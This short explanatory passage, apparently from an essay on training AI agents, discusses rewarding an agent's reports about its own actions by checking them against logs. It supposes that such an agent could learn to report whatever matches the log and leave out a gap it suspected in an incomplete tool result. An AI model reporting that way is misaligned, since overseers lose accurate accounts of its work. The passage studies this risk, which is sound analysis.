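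An agent's reports about its own actions are relatively easy to check, because a log can show whether it opened a file or ran a test. A developer can therefore reward these reports for being true without relying on anyone's opinion. But an agent trained this way might learn to report whatever agrees with the log instead of what happened. If a tool returned an incomplete table without an error, an agent that had learned to report what happened would mention any gap it suspected, while one that had learned to match the log could leave it out.
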